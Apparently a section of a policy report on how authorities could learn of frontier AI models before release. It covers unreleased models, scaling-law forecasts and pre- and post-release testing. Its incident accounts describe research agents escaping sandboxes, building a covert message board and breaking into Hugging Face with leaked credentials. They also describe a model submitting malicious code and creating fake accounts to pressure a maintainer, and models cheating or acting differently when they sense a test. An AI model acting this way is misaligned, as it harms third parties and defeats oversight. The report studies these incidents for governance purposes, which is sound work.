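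*Meta's superintelligence lab considers shift to closed AI model* (2025) recounts a July New York Times report that Meta had finished training Behemoth and that leading staff had discussed abandoning it in favour of a closed model. The newspaper's sources blamed disappointing internal results for the delay in releasing it. Business Ghana's *Meta built its AI reputation on openness* quotes a Meta spokesperson as saying, "We haven't released everything we've developed historically". Meta does not appear to have released Behemoth since. Meta itself disclosed the model's existence and early results, but the claim that training had finished and the reason given for not releasing the model come from the newspapers' unnamed sources.

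Behemoth still affected models that the public uses. TechRepublic's *Meta Delays Its Next Big AI Launch* points out that Meta had already used it to train Scout and Maverick, the two Llama 4 models it did release. Epoch AI's preliminary estimate of Behemoth's training compute is 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP, above the EU's threshold of 10^25, but Scout and Maverick are probably well below it. Both use 17 billion parameters on each token, so by the usual formula either would need about 98 trillion training tokens to reach the threshold, more than six times as many as Llama 3 405B was trained on. Under the European Commission's guidelines, Behemoth's compute does not count towards that of Scout or Maverick, so an authority notified only of released models above the threshold would probably not have heard of any of the three.

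Anthropic said in June 2024 that it would release Claude 3.5 Opus later that year, but The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that it never did. It is not publicly known whether Anthropic cancelled the model before training, stopped partway or finished it. Amodei has said that no larger or more expensive model played any part in training Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If so, Opus did not act as a teacher for Sonnet the way Behemoth did for Scout and Maverick, but Anthropic could still have trained Opus.

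Claude Mythos Preview is much better documented but harder to classify, because Anthropic supplied it only to selected partners. A register with a single yes-or-no column for "released" could not show that outside organisations used the model while the public had no access.

A planned model can also come out under a different name. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4.5, known inside the company as Orion, probably finished training in September 2024, about five months before its release. According to The Decoder, OpenAI originally planned to launch GPT-5 by the middle of 2024, then announced that GPT-4.5 would come first. A register that listed models by product name could have shown one overdue model and one unplanned model. The authority would do better to number each training run and let the developer change the model's name.

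In June 2026 Reuters' *Meta repeatedly pushes back new AI model release for developers, WSJ says* (2026) reported, again citing people familiar with the matter, that Meta had several times postponed giving outside developers access to its Muse Spark model and had no date for it. Five weeks later Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark 1.1* announced an upgraded version, apparently with access for developers. A notice based on the original date would have described a real model but given the wrong timing.

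### Why the cases cannot yield a rate

The share of planned models that are never released cannot be calculated from Epoch AI's list of 33, because the list contains only models that developers have disclosed. Behemoth is on it because Meta announced the model before finishing it. If Behemoth were the only one of the 33 that never came out, the rate would be 3 per cent. But if developers had also quietly abandoned another 33 models of the same size, the true rate would be 34 out of 66, or 52 per cent, and the public record would be the same.

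The cases also come from a few companies that journalists watch closely. Meta's troubles with Behemoth leaked to two newspapers, but a similar failure at a less prominent company might never have become public. Any count also depends on its cutoff date. In October 2024, GPT-4.5 would have looked like a finished model that OpenAI was withholding. To calculate a fair rate, researchers would have to follow every training run planned in a given period for long enough, perhaps two years, to see what became of it.

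Developers may also release a smaller share of their best models in future. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports that half of the 20 interviewed researchers who gave a clear answer expected companies to keep models capable of AI research to themselves, while a fifth expected public release. One predicted that companies would train a large model, keep it, and sell cheaper models distilled from it. These are the opinions of a small group, and others in the study mentioned commercial pressure to release. If the prediction is right, more of the models that are never released will still be heavily used.

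### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, a model that OpenAI never meant to release played the main part in a break-in at another company. According to the fullest account, a technical report OpenAI published on 26 August, OpenAI had been testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. It ran them as agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, inside sandboxes meant to cut them off from the internet. It also switched off some of the usual safeguards so that the results would show the models' full abilities.

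OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that in May and June the company started reinforcement learning for several research models it did not intend to release. On 12 May, during training, an agent that lacked a file it needed left a note asking for it on an internal server that supplied software packages. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and the server became a message board that nobody at OpenAI had planned. By 26 May, agents had used a flaw in the server to reach the internet. An internal team noticed some of this activity at about that time.

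A security alert on 27 June led staff to agents using the server in this way during a test, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. On 4 July the agents overloaded the server. OpenAI took it offline, found that agents had gained administrator access, closed the gaps it knew of and resumed the tests on 7 July. The leaders handling the problem did not yet understand why the message board mattered.

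The next day, agents found new ways to reach the internet and to leave messages. Many were stuck. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Some agents inferred that Hugging Face, where AI developers share models and data, might hold the answers. On 10 July, one of them found 14 working login credentials that Hugging Face users had exposed online, and posted them for the others. Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took passwords and keys, and downloaded four private code repositories.

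Hugging Face disclosed a break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July, linked it to the break-in the next day and announced the link on 21 July.

Two models took part in the attacks. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells, ran with reduced safeguards, and its agents repeated one of the attacks and copied some private data. But an internal-only research model, used by a few staff, had the "broadest confirmed role" and carried out the main chain of attacks. It was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents.

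OpenAI (2026) at first called the model a "pre-release model", which suggested a coming product. A week later the company clarified that it was a research prototype that OpenAI had never intended to release. By then OpenAI had stopped training and running the model and locked away its weights. It also postponed other large reinforcement learning runs, so the incident may have delayed unrelated models.

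A duty to notify at release would never have applied to this prototype. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) and The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* both note that it is disputed whether the EU's rules cover such a model. The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal would have covered it whether or not OpenAI planned to sell it, provided its training exceeded 10^26 operations. OpenAI has not published the number of operations or said whether it built the prototype from a model it had already trained. If it did, an authority that treats all versions of a model as one might not have received a separate notice for the prototype.

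The most useful information for an authority would have been what emerged during training. The first unauthorised internet access occurred on 26 May, 46 days before the first attack that ran code at Hugging Face on 11 July. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. An authority that knew of the training run could have asked whether the model had tried to get around its restrictions, though the answer would have depended on whether the right people at OpenAI had connected the signs.

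Most of this account comes from OpenAI, whose models caused the damage. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page independent analysis. But OpenAI asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Their analysis therefore does little to verify OpenAI's account of May and June, the period that matters most for early notice.

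### What developers disclose about internal models

OpenAI described its prototype in detail because the prototype had broken into another company's systems. Developers otherwise disclose little about models they keep internal, and most of what they do disclose concerns models they later announce. Charnock and colleagues collected examples of these disclosures. OpenAI disclosed that its researchers had used Codex, its coding agent, to monitor and debug the training of new versions of Codex. Anthropic published test results for Claude Mythos Preview and reported that its staff felt about four times as productive when they used it.

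Outsiders sometimes see more of a developer's internal work. Anthropic chose to give METR internal documents and answer its questions for a report on the risk that Anthropic's models might sabotage the company's work. It also chose to let David Rein of METR spend three weeks attacking some of the systems it uses to monitor its agents, and he found several new weaknesses.

The law requires more, but only in general terms. Under the EU's Code of Practice, a Model Report must describe how the company has used the model and expects to use it, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. Charnock and colleagues point out that neither the Code nor California's law specifies what a company must reveal about the models it uses internally.

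Charnock and colleagues suggest that companies report on any model that does sensitive work, such as AI research, producing training data or maintaining core systems, even if the public can use it too. This is broader than the usual definition, which covers only models that no one outside the company can use, and would include GPT-5.6 Sol if OpenAI used it for its own research. Companies would report what share of their internal computing goes to the models covered, how long those models work without a person steering them, and how many changes to the training process a human expert reviews. They would also publish results on a few standard tests of AI research ability at each major internal update or every 90 days, whichever came first.

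A model still in testing could fall outside even this definition. OpenAI's prototype caused damage during an evaluation, not while helping staff with their work. Charnock and colleagues also do not ask companies how many training runs they have cancelled or how many finished models they have shelved. Each developer could tell an authority every year how many large runs it had planned, started and finished, and how many of the resulting models it had released. The authority could publish industry-wide totals without naming any model, which after two or three years would give the first real estimate of how many planned models are never released.

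## Predicting a model's capabilities before it is trained

An authority that receives a planning notice will want to know what the model will be able to do. The developer can only forecast this, usually by extrapolating from much smaller models, as Meta did for Llama 3. The European Commission already accepts forecast benchmark results from developers who argue that their model poses no systemic risk. The reliability of these forecasts depends on what the developer is trying to predict.

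### Scaling laws

In the large pre-training run, a language model learns to predict the next token of a text. Its loss measures how far its predictions were from the tokens that actually followed, so a lower loss is better. Scaling laws are formulas that relate the loss to the size of the model and the amount of training data. The best-known one comes from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), which researchers usually call the Chinchilla paper after the model it introduced:

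loss = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain even with unlimited parameters and data, because nobody can predict text perfectly. A / N^α shrinks as the model gets larger, and B / D^β shrinks as the developer adds data. Researchers fit A, B, E, α and β to the final losses of a series of small models, then put in the N and D of the model they plan to build to predict its loss.

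Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so the formula also gives the best loss a developer can reach with a compute budget C:

loss − E ∝ C^(−αβ / (α + β))

If α and β were both 0.3, the exponent would be −0.15, and a hundredfold increase in compute would halve the part of the loss that training can remove. An error of 30 per cent in the compute estimate, the most the European Commission allows, would change that part of the loss by only about 4 per cent, so the compute figure in a planning notice is accurate enough to forecast the loss.

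The formula itself is a bigger source of error. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (Li and Maddison, 2026) tested it on the original Chinchilla data, which it fits well as a whole. When Li and Maddison fitted it only to the smaller runs and predicted runs with up to 50 times as much compute, the predictions were noticeably worse, and the error grew as the gap widened. Their own formula, which also accounts for how many examples the model processes between adjustments, stayed more accurate across gaps of up to a thousandfold. But their largest run used 6 × 10^19 FLOP, less than a 150,000th of the EU's threshold.

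Many failed forecasts may come from careless small-scale experiments. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) attribute these failures to poor tuning of hyperparameters, settings such as the learning rate that a developer chooses before training. They fitted a scaling law to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested it on one with 268 million. Trying 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each size produced no usable law, while 64 produced a rough one and 256 an accurate one. Small models are especially sensitive to these settings. At 4 million parameters, 7.9 per cent of combinations came close to the best loss, compared with 28.1 per cent at 134 million. An authority that receives a forecast would therefore need to know how thoroughly the developer tuned its small models. Lourie and colleagues warn that extrapolation compounds small errors even when the tuning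 is good.

### OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-4

The best-known public forecasts for a large model are in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI very accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss on a collection of the company's own code kept out of the training data. It made the prediction shortly after the main training run began, without using any partial results, by fitting a curve to models that used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute.

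OpenAI also predicted GPT-4's results on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, from models with no more than a thousandth of the compute. It assumed that the pass rate, the share of attempts that solve a problem, follows this rule:

−average of log(pass rate) = α × C^(−k)

Here α and k are constants that OpenAI fitted to the small models' results. The method needs a pass rate above zero, so OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems. It sorted the others into six groups by difficulty and registered its predictions before training ended. The predictions were accurate for most groups, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

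Leaving out the hardest problems is reasonable for a test of programming, but it is a serious limitation for a regulator. Regulators most need advance warning of dangerous abilities that no existing model has. Small models would fail every test of these abilities, so their results would show no trend from which to predict a larger model's performance.

Extrapolating from smaller models can also get the direction of change wrong. Earlier models had done worse as they got larger on Hindsight Neglect, a task about judging whether a bet was sensible regardless of its outcome, but GPT-4 reversed this trend. OpenAI wrote that "certain capabilities remain hard to predict". It said it would register predictions for various capabilities before large training runs, and hoped that other developers would do the same.

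### Why test scores are harder to predict than loss

The way researchers score a test can hide steady progress. On a multiple-choice test, they count a question as correct if the model gives the right answer a higher probability than any other option. Suppose a larger model raises the probability of the right answer from 20 to 30 per cent, but also raises that of one wrong answer from 10 to 35 per cent. The model has got better at predicting the right answer, yet its score on this question falls from one to zero.

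*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) measured how much predictability is lost at each step of scoring a benchmark, using five families of models and twelve benchmarks. On ARC Challenge, the science test for which Meta forecast Llama 3's score, the probability of the right answer was strongly correlated with training compute for about 90 per cent of questions. When the right answer was compared with the other options, the correlation was strong for only 40 per cent, and scoring each answer as right or wrong weakened it further. To forecast the score, a developer must therefore also predict the probabilities the model will give the wrong answers.

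### The dispute over sudden jumps

Models sometimes seem to acquire an ability all at once. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not. By this definition, nobody can forecast an emergent ability simply by extrapolating from smaller models' results.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that apparent jumps in capability depend on the researchers' choice of metric. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and counts as correct only if all ten are right. If the chance of getting each token right rises from 50 to 80 and then to 95 per cent, the chance of a fully correct answer rises from 0.1 to 11 and then to 60 per cent. Researchers who score only complete answers see a jump, but they could have forecast the improvement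 by measuring individual tokens, where it is gradual.

Later experiments found jumps that this does not explain. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) used continuous measures, such as the probability of the right answer, on two large knowledge tests. Performance still began to improve only after the loss fell below a certain point. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained models to do addition with different random seeds, which set details such as a model's starting parameters. The results fell into separate clusters even on a continuous measure. If large models behave the same way, two training runs that follow the same plan could produce models with different abilities.

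The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026) concludes that the choice of metric explains some but not all reported jumps in capability. Researchers have also seen sharp changes in continuous measures and in models' internal workings during single training runs. An earlier survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), reached much the same conclusion.

The all-or-nothing result often matters most to a regulator. An attack on a computer network may require ten steps and fail if any one of them fails, just as a ten-token answer is wrong if any token is wrong. Forecasters could predict the danger only if they knew the steps in advance and could measure a smaller model's chance of completing each one.

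### How often scores follow a curve

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study. Scores on only 18 of them (39 per cent) improved smoothly and predictably as the loss fell. Scores on the others got worse, rose and fell, fluctuated widely, showed no trend or improved abruptly. The pattern also changed with the details of the experiment. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, scores rose and fell in one study and followed a clean curve in another that used some of the same training data.

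Researchers at Apple got much better results. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, carried out 130 training runs, with models of up to 17 billion parameters, and predicted scores on twelve benchmarks directly from compute:

−log(score) = A / C^α

For multiple-choice tests, the researchers rescaled the score so that random guessing scores zero. They fitted the formula to training runs of up to 6 × 10^21 FLOP and used it to predict the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The predictions were off by 2.0 percentage points on average. The largest error was 5.6 points, on a set of school mathematics problems.

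Apple's researchers controlled their training data and kept the ratio of tokens to parameters constant, as a developer could when forecasting its own model. Their result is therefore probably the better guide to how well a careful developer can forecast scores on a familiar test. However, they left out runs that scored less than five points above guessing, so the method again covers only tasks that small models can already partly do. They also extrapolated over a much shorter distance than Meta had to for Llama 3 405B.

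An authority would not have the developer's small runs, but it could compare the planned compute with results from published models. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) collected results for about 5,000 models and tested more than 2,000 others. For each level of compute, it estimated the score that only the best 2 per cent of models exceed after post-training. At 10^24 FLOP, that score was 83 per cent on a test of following instructions and 54 per cent on a set of hard mathematics problems.

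For four of the six benchmarks, a curve fitted to one period still held in the next, with the share of models below it within two percentage points of the intended 98 per cent. Most of these periods lasted only three months, much less than a developer needs to go from plan to release. But the curves also held for most of the newer models, released up to March 2026, except in mathematics, where the best scores kept rising.

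Zhang and colleagues also found that three common factors explained about 95 per cent of the differences between models on the six scores. Only the strongest factor, which is close to a measure of general capability, clearly rose with compute. An authority can therefore use a planned model's compute to estimate roughly how capable it will be overall, but not what it will be unusually good at.

Even a good forecast of general capability is coarse. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) places models on a single scale, on which the best models improved by about 0.55 units a year, roughly the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. The top ten models were within about 0.2 units of each other, which is a little over four months of progress, so an error of that size in a forecast could place the tenth-best model first.

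### What changes after the plan

The simplest scaling laws describe only pre-training, but post-training affects some abilities much more than others. Zhang and colleagues found that pre-trained models already scored close to the best attainable on a knowledge test but far below it in mathematics and instruction following. A forecast based on pre-training alone would have been nearly right about the models' knowledge but would have greatly underestimated their mathematical ability.

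Reinforcement learning is hard to forecast even after it has begun. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) gave eleven language models and several statistical methods the first 20 per cent of real training runs, along with each run's settings and code, and had them predict the rest. They scored each forecast by how much it reduced the error compared with repeating the last value. The best forecasters cut the error by 66 per cent for loss curves, but by only 43 per cent for rewards in reinforcement learning. None could reliably pick out the runs that would later fail. Seeing similar earlier runs reduced the error on loss curves by 39 per cent, so a developer that repeats a familiar method can forecast better than one that tries something new, although at the planning stage neither has any of the run to forecast from.

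Users can also get more out of a finished model by letting it compute for longer or try repeatedly. If a model solves a task in 5 per cent of attempts and the attempts are independent, it has a 92 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 50. Krajewski and colleagues extended their formula to repeated attempts at programming problems, and its predictions were off by 2.8 percentage points on average. So a forecaster who knows how many attempts users will make can predict part of this effect. A developer planning a model can only guess that number, because it depends largely on future prices and how much users are willing to spend.

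The tools used with a model can affect its capabilities as much as replacing it with a new model. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software faults. The model repaired about 33 per cent of them with a simple program that let it run commands and edit files, and 62.2 per cent with the best public program built around it.

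Any fixed relation between compute and ability goes out of date as training methods improve. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the best attainable score on hard mathematics for a 13-billion-parameter model rose from 3 per cent at the start of the period their data cover to 94 per cent at the end. On a knowledge test, the estimated best score rose only from 15 to 52 per cent.

This may be why the release date can be a better predictor than compute. When Pimpale and colleagues tested their methods on past models, the best method using release dates had a typical error of 8.2 percentage points for the leading models, compared with 10.5 for the best method using compute. A planning notice would therefore be more useful for forecasting if it included the expected release date.

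Their own forecast was too low. In February 2025 they predicted that AI agents with the best available tools would solve 66 per cent of the tasks in Cybench, a set of cybersecurity challenges, by January 2026. They expected agents to reach 90 per cent around December 2026, with a 95 per cent interval from April 2026 to April 2029. According to *Cybench*, a third-party page that copies results from an Anthropic system card, Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, scored 89 per cent. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 100 per cent three months later. Anthropic used only 35 of the 40 tasks, but Opus 4.5 would still have scored 78 per cent if it had failed the other five.

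Pimpale and colleagues had warned that this might happen, because their method did not account for the new reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. According to *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, every model that advanced the frontier after October 2024 was a reasoning model, so the shift that probably made the forecast inaccurate had already begun when they made it.

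### Claude Mythos Preview

Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, is a good test of what an authority could have learned from a planning notice. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cybersecurity tests into one index and compared models with the trend since early 2025. The index mostly measures exploit development, or turning a known software flaw into a working attack. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90 per cent interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

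An authority that relied on the trend would have expected a model this good at exploits in about November 2026, or between July 2026 and May 2027 given the trend's uncertainty interval. If it had planned to have its tests and defences ready by November, they would have come seven months too late.

If Anthropic had filed a notice before training Claude Mythos Preview, the authority could have inferred from the compute figure that the model would probably be among the most capable overall. It could also have expected better cyber skills, since the whole field was improving. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, describes the model as a step up at a time when performance was already rising fast. These expectations would have been enough reason to prepare cybersecurity tests and ask how Anthropic would protect the weights.

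The compute figure might even have explained part of the jump. *Claude Mythos #3*, by the commentator thezvi, argues that the model does not break the trend after accounting for its larger size and the time that had passed. If so, a notice would have given the authority information that the public trend lacked. Anthropic does not appear to have published the model's training compute, so outsiders cannot check this.

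The notice could not have shown how much better Mythos Preview would be than its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, at developing exploits. Opus 4.6 already had a perfect score on Cybench, so a correct forecast of 100 per cent for Mythos Preview would have shown no improvement. The gap became clear on newer and harder tests, such as ExploitBench and ExploitGym, and a developer cannot forecast scores on tests that do not yet exist.

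Even if these tests had existed, earlier models' results would have given little warning of what Mythos Preview could do. Anthropic describes a "capability cliff" in exploit development. All the models it tested could trigger the flaws, but only recent ones made progress towards a working attack, and only Mythos Preview got past the next major barrier. Every earlier model scored zero at that level, so there was no trend from which to predict Mythos Preview's result.

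The model also changed late in its development. An early version was close to GPT-5.5 in cyber ability, according to Epoch AI, while the version that partners received was much better. The difference equals roughly four months of progress on the index. Even a perfect forecast of the early version's ability would have underestimated the version that partners received.

Two months after partners received the model, it was still unclear how much better it was than earlier ones at finding flaws, which is a separate skill from exploiting them. Twenty-one organisations recorded 142 per cent more serious flaws than the 2025 baseline in April and 262 per cent more in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million of free use for such searches, so greater spending could explain much of the increase. In curl, a heavily checked software library, the model found one minor flaw and raised four false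 alarms. If outsiders could not measure this skill in a finished model, a forecast of it made before training would have been of little use.

### What an authority can rely on at the planning stage

The developer can give a reliable compute figure. It can also forecast the loss well if it has tuned its small models carefully, but a loss figure alone is of little use to an authority. A forecast of general capability is useful if the developer gives a range and compares the planned model with existing ones. Forecasts of individual test scores deserve some trust when small models do better than chance, the developer keeps its data and methods much the same, and scores are not close to the test's maximum.

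Specific dangerous abilities usually don't meet these conditions. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) notes that the signs of biological risk may differ from those of a jump in cyber skills, so a developer would need a separate forecast for each danger. It proposes using a new model's benchmark scores to estimate how much the model would help people cause harm, because studies with human participants can take months. At the planning stage, the benchmark scores would also be forecasts, so the final estimate would combine the errors of both steps.

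A developer also cannot promise that a planned model will lack a dangerous capability. According to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), people often discover unexpected capabilities only after a system is in use, and current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability even in a finished model.

Forecasts are more likely to be too low than too high, because better post-training, tools and longer computation mostly raise scores after the forecast is made. The predictions for Cybench and the trend before Mythos Preview were both too low. Some models do fall short, as GPT-4 did on the easiest programming problems and Llama 4 Behemoth reportedly did in Meta's internal tests. An authority deciding how well a developer should protect a model's weights would still do better to treat the forecast as a minimum.

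Reach and misuse depend on decisions that the developer and others have yet to make. A developer can state how it intends to release a model, but it may change its plan after learning more about the model. If Anthropic had told an authority before training that it planned a general release of Mythos Preview, both that statement and any estimate of user numbers based on it would have been wrong. Misuse also depends on which safeguards the developer adds and how quickly other people fix the software that the model could attack.

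## Testing models during training, before release and after it

Once training begins, a developer can replace some of its forecasts with measurements. The best evidence on what testers learn at each later stage comes from cybersecurity, where the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has run the same exercises on successive models and published the results.

### Partly trained models

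OpenAI tests its models and also watches how they behave during training, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). It then monitors them when they are used internally and has other AI agents search for misbehaviour.

In August 2026 OpenAI announced early test results for GPT-6 Astra, which was still in development. The model did so well that OpenAI could not rule out that it had reached "Critical", the top level on the company's own scale of cyber ability. A model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target given only a general goal. OpenAI had rated its earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher than "High".

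A regulator would have found this finding more useful than a compute figure because it identified a specific danger. It came only a few weeks before OpenAI released the model in early September, but that was enough time to work on safeguards. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of a set of requests designed to get round its safeguards, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

A low score at this stage would have been much less informative, because Claude Mythos Preview improved so much late in its development that a reassuring result on an early version would soon have been out of date. A duty to report test results during training would therefore work best if developers had to report only when a snapshot reaches a level of ability fixed in advance, or when they can no longer rule out that it has.

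### A four-day test before release

Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that AISI tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November 2026. AISI used Zero Energy, a simulated company network that a model has to break into on its own. AISI built the network with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. AISI had planted a weak route for models to find in its earlier simulations but did not plant one in this network, according to its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). AISI also tested two older OpenAI models, and all three ran with their cyber safeguards disabled.

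| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

If AISI had stopped every run after 24 hours, it would have recorded at most five successes in GPT-6 Astra's 11 runs, and the model would have looked unreliable. Its median time was 42.6 hours, so at least six runs took at least that long. GPT-5.6 Sol might also have succeeded with more time, more computing power or different prompts, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

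Some of the test conditions helped the models. A setup error gave them more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended, though it gave them no login details. There were also no security staff watching the network. Other conditions may have held the models back, since they had no internet access and the network was smaller than most companies', with fewer ways in. AISI regards the result as a minimum estimate of what the models can do. It also thinks the result supports OpenAI's rating of both Astra models as Critical, so the concern raised by the early tests in August was justified.

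AISI took five months to design, build and secure the Zero Energy test network, and the models solved it the first time it was used. The four days of testing would fit within the 30 days of access that the US framework allows, but an authority that started building such a network when it received the model would finish about four months after release. Notice at the planning stage would give the authority enough time. It could also build tests continuously without waiting for notice, and probably should, since it can use the same test on models from several companies.

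OpenAI published the system card for GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, four days after the test ended, and AISI published its results on 1 December. In four days a company can change its filters or decide who gets access, but it cannot retrain a large model. OpenAI told the Guardian that it had launched the model with tighter safeguards on higher-risk cyber requests and extra vetting for people who wanted broader access.

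The choice of test matters as much as the time allowed. On the Zero Energy test, GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded and GPT-6 Astra always did. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, compared the same two models on 226 separate challenges. Astra solved 86 (38 per cent) and Sol solved 34 (15 per cent). noze's *GPT-6 Astra* points out that Astra also scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, but only 39 per cent on a version rebuilt with software flaws from the previous three months. An authority that saw only the 100 per cent score might have concluded that the model could exploit almost any software flaw.

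### Limited access

When a developer supplies a model to selected partners first, an authority can test it again before the public gets it. AISI did this with Claude Mythos Preview, using The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. According to gentic.news, Mythos Preview completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 2 of 10. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that AISI later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts.

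Ten attempts are too few to measure such a change well. If the two versions were equally able, there would still be an 18 per cent chance of a gap at least this large in the newer one's favour, according to Fisher's exact test, a standard check for small samples. GPT-5.5's figure also rose between the two reports, from two successes to three. A second exercise, a simulated industrial control system called Cooling Tower, provides better evidence. No earlier model had completed it, and the newer Mythos Preview did so in 3 of 10 attempts. An authority that had based its precautions on the first round of tests would have had to revise them while the model was still with partners.

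In July 2026, another AISI test during limited access revealed dangerous behaviour. AISI had Claude Mythos 5, the version that Anthropic supplies only to trusted partners, try to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, and gave it internet access, as a real attacker would have. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions beyond the exercise that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. AISI (2026) found that no real-world harm resulted.

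Testers can easily miss rare behaviour. If a model does something once in 43 runs on average, a tester who runs it ten times has a 21 per cent chance of seeing it, and would need 128 runs for a 95 per cent chance. A short test before release can therefore show that a model is able to do something, but is much weaker evidence that the model will not do it.

The incident also led AISI to pause its highest-risk cyber evaluations while it tightened its controls on internet access and introduced live monitoring, and it resumed most of its work at the end of September, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra during the pause. It supplied the model to a limited set of organisations first and planned to open it to paying users over the following days, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. An authority that first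 heard of the model on launch day could hardly have arranged a test in that time, even with all its staff available.

### After public release

Anyone can test a model once it is public, and outsiders sometimes find things that the official tests missed. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes an experiment run soon after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2. In a test environment where the model could cheat by taking an obvious shortcut, it did so in 34 per cent of runs. When peralice added a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour, the rate fell to 7 per cent. The same line barely affected the previous model, Fable 5.1, whose rate fell from 57 to 53 per cent. The experiment took a couple of days and covered one environment, so the result is tentative.

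Developers can also compare how models behave in tests and in real use. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied how six models respond to a warning, restriction or obstacle during a long task. All six made the right choice less often in OpenAI's safety tests than in comparable situations in real use. Outsiders lack the records needed for such a comparison, so an authority that wants one has to ask the developer.

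### Models that recognise tests

In both studies, the models' behaviour depended on how they interpreted the situation. This affects tests before release most, because an authority then has little other evidence. The Chinese news site ifeng reports that in 96 per cent of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether someone was evaluating it. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Neo Research found the same ability in two Chinese models, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

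A model can think about being tested without changing what it does. Anthropic examined the internal workings of Mythos 5.2 during its automated audits and found that awareness of being tested had shaped a substantive choice in 43 per cent of transcripts, compared with 32–36 per cent for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company does little to estimate how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

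It is hard to guess whether a model will behave better or worse in tests than in real use. Fable 5.2 behaved better when told about the benchmark, whereas OpenAI's models did worse in tests than in real use. Hsu and Arnesen found that telling a model only that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation measured changed the results substantially. A false description moved the results in the opposite direction from a true one. An authority therefore cannot correct for this by marking every result down by a fixed amount.

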